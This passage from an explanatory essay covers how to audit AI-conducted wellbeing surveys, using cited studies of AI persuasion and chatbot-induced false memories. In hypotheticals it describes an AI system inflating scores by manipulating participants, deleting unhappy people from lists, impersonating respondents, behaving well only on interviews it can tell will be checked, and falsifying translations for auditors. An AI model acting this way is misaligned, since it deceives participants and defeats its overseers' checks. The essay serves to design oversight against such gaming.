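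| Supplies the translations or summaries that auditors use | Scores match the translations | Averages 7.1 if interviewers write down the numbers themselves, or 7.4 if the AI translates for them too |

### Persuading people before the interview

Suppose the system also runs an assistant that helps participants book appointments and fill in forms. For months it tells Ana how well she is coping and how much worse things are for others. When an AI interviewer calls, she rates her wellbeing 8. She would give a human the same answer, and random assignment doesn't reveal the assistant's influence because people in both arms have used it.

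A system that could identify the 1,550 people in the human arm would need to persuade only them, and could alter the AI arm's answers in easier ways. If the survey team rolls the dice for assignment months ahead and publishes the formula, anyone can work out who those people are. The team could instead roll the dice each morning for that day's calls.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and expert human persuaders. It comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and covers four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their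 agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

The AI shifted agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. It did better than every group of humans, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

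| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. This advantage might not carry over to Ana's view of her own life, since an AI can tell her many things she doesn't know about immigration policy, but fewer about how she is doing.

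Most of the effect also faded. The researchers asked people for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On a 0-to-10 scale, those two AI effects would be about 1.3 points and 0.2 points. If life satisfaction moved as easily as opinions about policy, the system could raise the average by 0.3 points by talking to 23% of participants just before their interviews. If the interviews came ten months after a single conversation, it would fall short even if it talked to everyone. But an assistant that Ana uses every week could keep renewing the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research and didn't ask anyone to rate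 their life.

### Changing what people remember

A system might also raise Ana's score by changing what she remembers of the past few months. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that chatbots can alter memories. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, and some of them then answered questions from an AI "police chatbot". Five of its 25 questions contained false details, such as a getaway car when the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with and reinforce people's answers.

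People who talked to this chatbot then gave false answers about 36.4% of those details, compared with 10.8% for people who had no interview. A week later the figures were 36.8% and 20.4%. The chatbot's effect shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the other group's memories got worse.

A later experiment with 180 people compared ways of adding false information to an account of an article they had just read (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). Discussing the article with a misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than reading a misleading summary. The chatbot also reduced how much correct information people remembered, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026).

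These chatbots misled people because researchers told them to. An ordinary AI interview can do less harm than a human one, or even help. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, researchers randomly assigned 78 children aged six to eight to answer questions about a video from either ChatGPT or a human. ChatGPT drew less false information overall, but only because it asked fewer questions. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot remembered more, and more accurately, in an interview a week later.

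All these experiments tested memories of something people had watched or read once. Ana has lived her life for years and talks about it with others, so her account of it may be harder for a chatbot to change. But "how satisfied are you with life" has no correct answer that she could check. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives a philosophical account of how a chatbot might influence her answer. Friends shape how we see our lives by asking about some experiences and not others, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations could do the same. This account makes lasting influence plausible but doesn't measure it.

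### Whether Ana is wrong about her life

On one reading, Ana's 8 isn't a result of tampering, because she would give a neutral interviewer the same answer. It counts as tampering only if we compare it with what she would have said had the AI never tried to persuade her. To choose between these comparisons, we have to ask whether Ana is reporting falsely or has really become more satisfied.

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people who adjust to hardship. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes adaptive preferences as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what seems possible. For example, the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

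*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) summarises the case against taking deprived people's answers at face value. Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum all argued that people adapt their preferences to bad conditions, so deprivation is likely to distort how they assess their own wellbeing. Elster objected in particular that these preferences aren't autonomous. Sen and Nussbaum proposed the capability approach as an alternative, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2007), its supporters think this gives a more objective picture of people's lives.

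By that standard, Ana's life hasn't improved. She is still behind on her rent and still in pain, and only her opinion has changed. An official who used her 8 to show that the programme works would be using her lowered expectations against her. Her case also seems worse than ordinary adaptation, because the AI changed her opinion on purpose and its operator benefits.

The opposite answer is that Ana's response is true, because the survey is meant to record her own judgement of her life and she gives it sincerely. People change how they judge their lives after therapy, religious conversion or a long talk with a friend, and we wouldn't normally call their later answers false. Stoic philosophers recommended wanting only what is within one's power. Breakey notes that few commentators would entirely dismiss preferences people have formed by adapting to their circumstances.

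Overruling Ana is also dangerous. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, argues that treating adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy is especially likely to lead people to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining these preferences in terms of wellbeing instead, in a way that allows for cultural differences. If officials replaced Ana's 8 with the 5 they think someone in her position should give, they would be recording their own judgment of her life instead of hers.

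The answer seems to depend partly on how the AI persuaded her. If it told her that her debts had been cancelled when they hadn't, her satisfaction is sincere but based on a false belief she would want to correct. If it reminded her of real friendships she had been neglecting, she may well be better off. The hardest case to judge is one where the AI says nothing false but gradually teaches her to expect less.

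Telling Ana how the assistant had influenced her and then asking again would provide more evidence. If she still says 8, it is harder to claim that the score isn't hers. A drop to 6 would be less conclusive, because learning that a machine has manipulated you could make anyone less satisfied for a while.

The government can decide about the programme without settling the philosophical question. It promised to continue the programme because it took an average of 7.2 as a sign that the programme was helping. If the assistant's reassurance produced the extra 0.3 points, the rest of the programme may have done nothing, even if people really are more satisfied. Officials who think the reassurance is worthwhile could offer it openly and judge it separately.

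### Comparing people the AI hasn't reached

To measure the assistant's influence, the programme could randomly assign some participants to a plain booking system instead of the assistant and have humans interview both groups. Using only human interviewers keeps the AI interviewer's mode effect out of the comparison. If each interviewer calls people from both groups, differences between interviewers largely cancel out too. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 1,570 interviews per group.

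The comparison has to begin before people use the assistant, because people who choose to avoid it may differ in other ways. Even with random assignment, the group without the assistant might be less satisfied because booking appointments is harder for them. That group should therefore get a plain system that does the same practical jobs, much as Hackenburg and colleagues gave their control group a neutral chat instead of no conversation.

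Some influence would still spread. Ana might repeat the assistant's reassurances to a neighbour in the other group, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. If participants talk to similar AI systems outside the programme, researchers may struggle to find anyone with little exposure.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Telling participants that the operator benefits financially from high scores might also make them less open to persuasion, but it could change how they answer the survey too.

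Officials can also look at outcomes that don't depend on what people say about themselves, such as rent arrears, hospital admissions or whether participants keep a job. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* notes that some scholars, including Sen, see people's tendency to adapt as a reason to use more objective measures. If average satisfaction rose by 0.3 but none of these outcomes improved, the government would have reason to examine what the assistant had been saying.

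It wouldn't be proof, because people can become happier without any change in their rent or health. Persuasion can also change behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

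Some records could even make harm look like improvement. If the assistant convinced Ana that her pain was nothing to worry about, she might stop seeing her doctor, and the fall in appointments would look like better health. It is safer to choose several outcomes in advance, including some that feeling more contented wouldn't easily change by itself, such as blood pressure or unpaid rent.

### A list the AI doesn't control

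In the parallel-interview design, people outside the AI system draw both samples from the programme's enrolment list, which protects the draw from tampering. But if the system maintains the list, it can raise the average to 7.4 by deleting an unhappy 9% of participants instead of failing to call them. Both arms then get 7.4 from honest interviews, and weighting the results to match the list can't correct for the deleted participants.

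The team should instead draw both samples from records that someone else keeps, such as the finance ministry's list of payments to participants. Auditors can also test the system's list by drawing names at random from the payment records and looking for each one on it. If 9% of the paid participants were missing from the system's list, the chance of finding all of the first 32 names would be just under 5%.

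A stricter test allows for the worst case, in which every missing participant would have answered 0. Leaving out 2.7% of participants would then be enough to raise a true average of 7.2 to a published 7.4. If 110 names were drawn at random and none were missing, that would rule out an omission that large at a 5% risk limit.

Auditors also need to check that the people on the system's list exist. A system that can imitate human speech could answer the telephone as an invented participant and give a human interviewer a life rating of 8. Auditors could draw names from the list, look for matching payments, and visit a few of those people in person. They should also compare telephone numbers, since a wrong number removes an unhappy person from both arms almost as effectively as deleting their name.

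The finance ministry's list won't help if the ministry copied it from the programme's database, because the same people will be missing from both. Payment records also leave out people who gave up on the programme before their first payment, and they may be among the least satisfied. Officials therefore have to decide whose wellbeing the 7.2 should describe before they choose a list.

### Choosing what to check after the records are fixed

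AI models can sometimes recognise that people are testing them, but a system may not need that ability if the survey's procedures reveal which interviews people will check. For example, auditors might announce the ten districts whose calls they will listen to, or choose only interviews from the first week.

Suppose the survey team sets aside 1,550 AI interviews for comparison with the human ones, and the AI system can see which interviews these are. The system conducts them neutrally and gets an average of 7.1, the same as the human arm. It then pushes up the answers in the other 98,450. The comparison shows no discrepancy, and the published average is still 7.4.

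The simplest remedy is to compare the human arm with every AI interview, or with a sample drawn after fieldwork ends, which would show the full 0.3-point difference. The team can also compare the labelled AI interviews with the rest, which requires no extra interviews. If the labels were random, the two averages should differ only by chance, with a standard error of about 0.05 points, so a gap of 0.3 would be six standard errors.

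For the record audit, auditors should likewise wait to choose interviews at random until the system has committed to its list of scores and an independent archive has the recordings. The system then can't escape detection by behaving well only in the selected interviews, because any interview might be selected.

Late selection works only for tampering that leaves a trace in the recordings. Auditors would still need the human arm to detect subtler influences, such as a warmer tone after high answers. Late selection also fails if some recordings can never be chosen, perhaps because nobody on the audit team speaks the language. A system that behaves well in an audited survey might behave differently in the next one if officials decide to stop the audits.

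### Auditors who don't rely on the AI's account

Suppose a fifth of the interviews are in languages the auditors don't speak, so the auditors use the system's English translations. The system raises those scores by an average of 1.5 points and changes the numbers in the translations to match. The national average rises by 0.3 points, and every score an auditor checks appears correct.

The human arm can still catch this if its interviewers speak the respondents' languages and write down the scores themselves. If the AI interprets for them, or turns their open conversations into ratings afterwards, it can raise their scores too, so the human arm is no longer an independent check.

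Summaries are risky even if every word in them is true. Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington examined 20 summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote of two short videos. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of them didn't mention that a car had hit a pedestrian. A summary of Ana's interview could similarly leave out that the system told her most people say eight.

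The same researchers tested whether a wrong summary affects people who have seen the original. People watched an animated accident at a junction and read an account of it a day or two later. Later, 83.6% identified the right road sign when the account had described it correctly, compared with 44.8% when the account had named the wrong sign. Telling people that an AI had written the account didn't significantly reduce its influence.

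Actively checking an AI's account helps but may not be enough. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI-generated police report affected what 432 people remembered from an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, says that errors in such reports can distort memory, and that two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

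The people in these experiments relied on memory, whereas an auditor can replay the recording. The results are therefore a stronger reason to avoid reading the summary first, or writing up findings from it later, than to avoid having a summary at all.

Auditors can avoid much of the problem with little effort. To check a score from 0 to 10, they need to recognise only eleven number words in each language, and they can write down what they hear before looking at any translation. Judging whether the questions were neutral requires someone who speaks the language well. If no such person is available, auditors should treat the recording as missing. If a fifth of the recordings were missing, auditors could never confirm an average of 7.2, so the operator would have good reason to pay for interpreters.

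For a large survey, auditors may want their own translation software, which should come from a different developer and run on computers the interviewing system can't reach. Bilingual staff should also check a random sample of its output, because different developers' models may be trained on similar data and make the same mistakes. If both models translate a local expression meaning "I can't complain" as "I am very satisfied", the translations will match, and only someone who knows the expression will notice the error.
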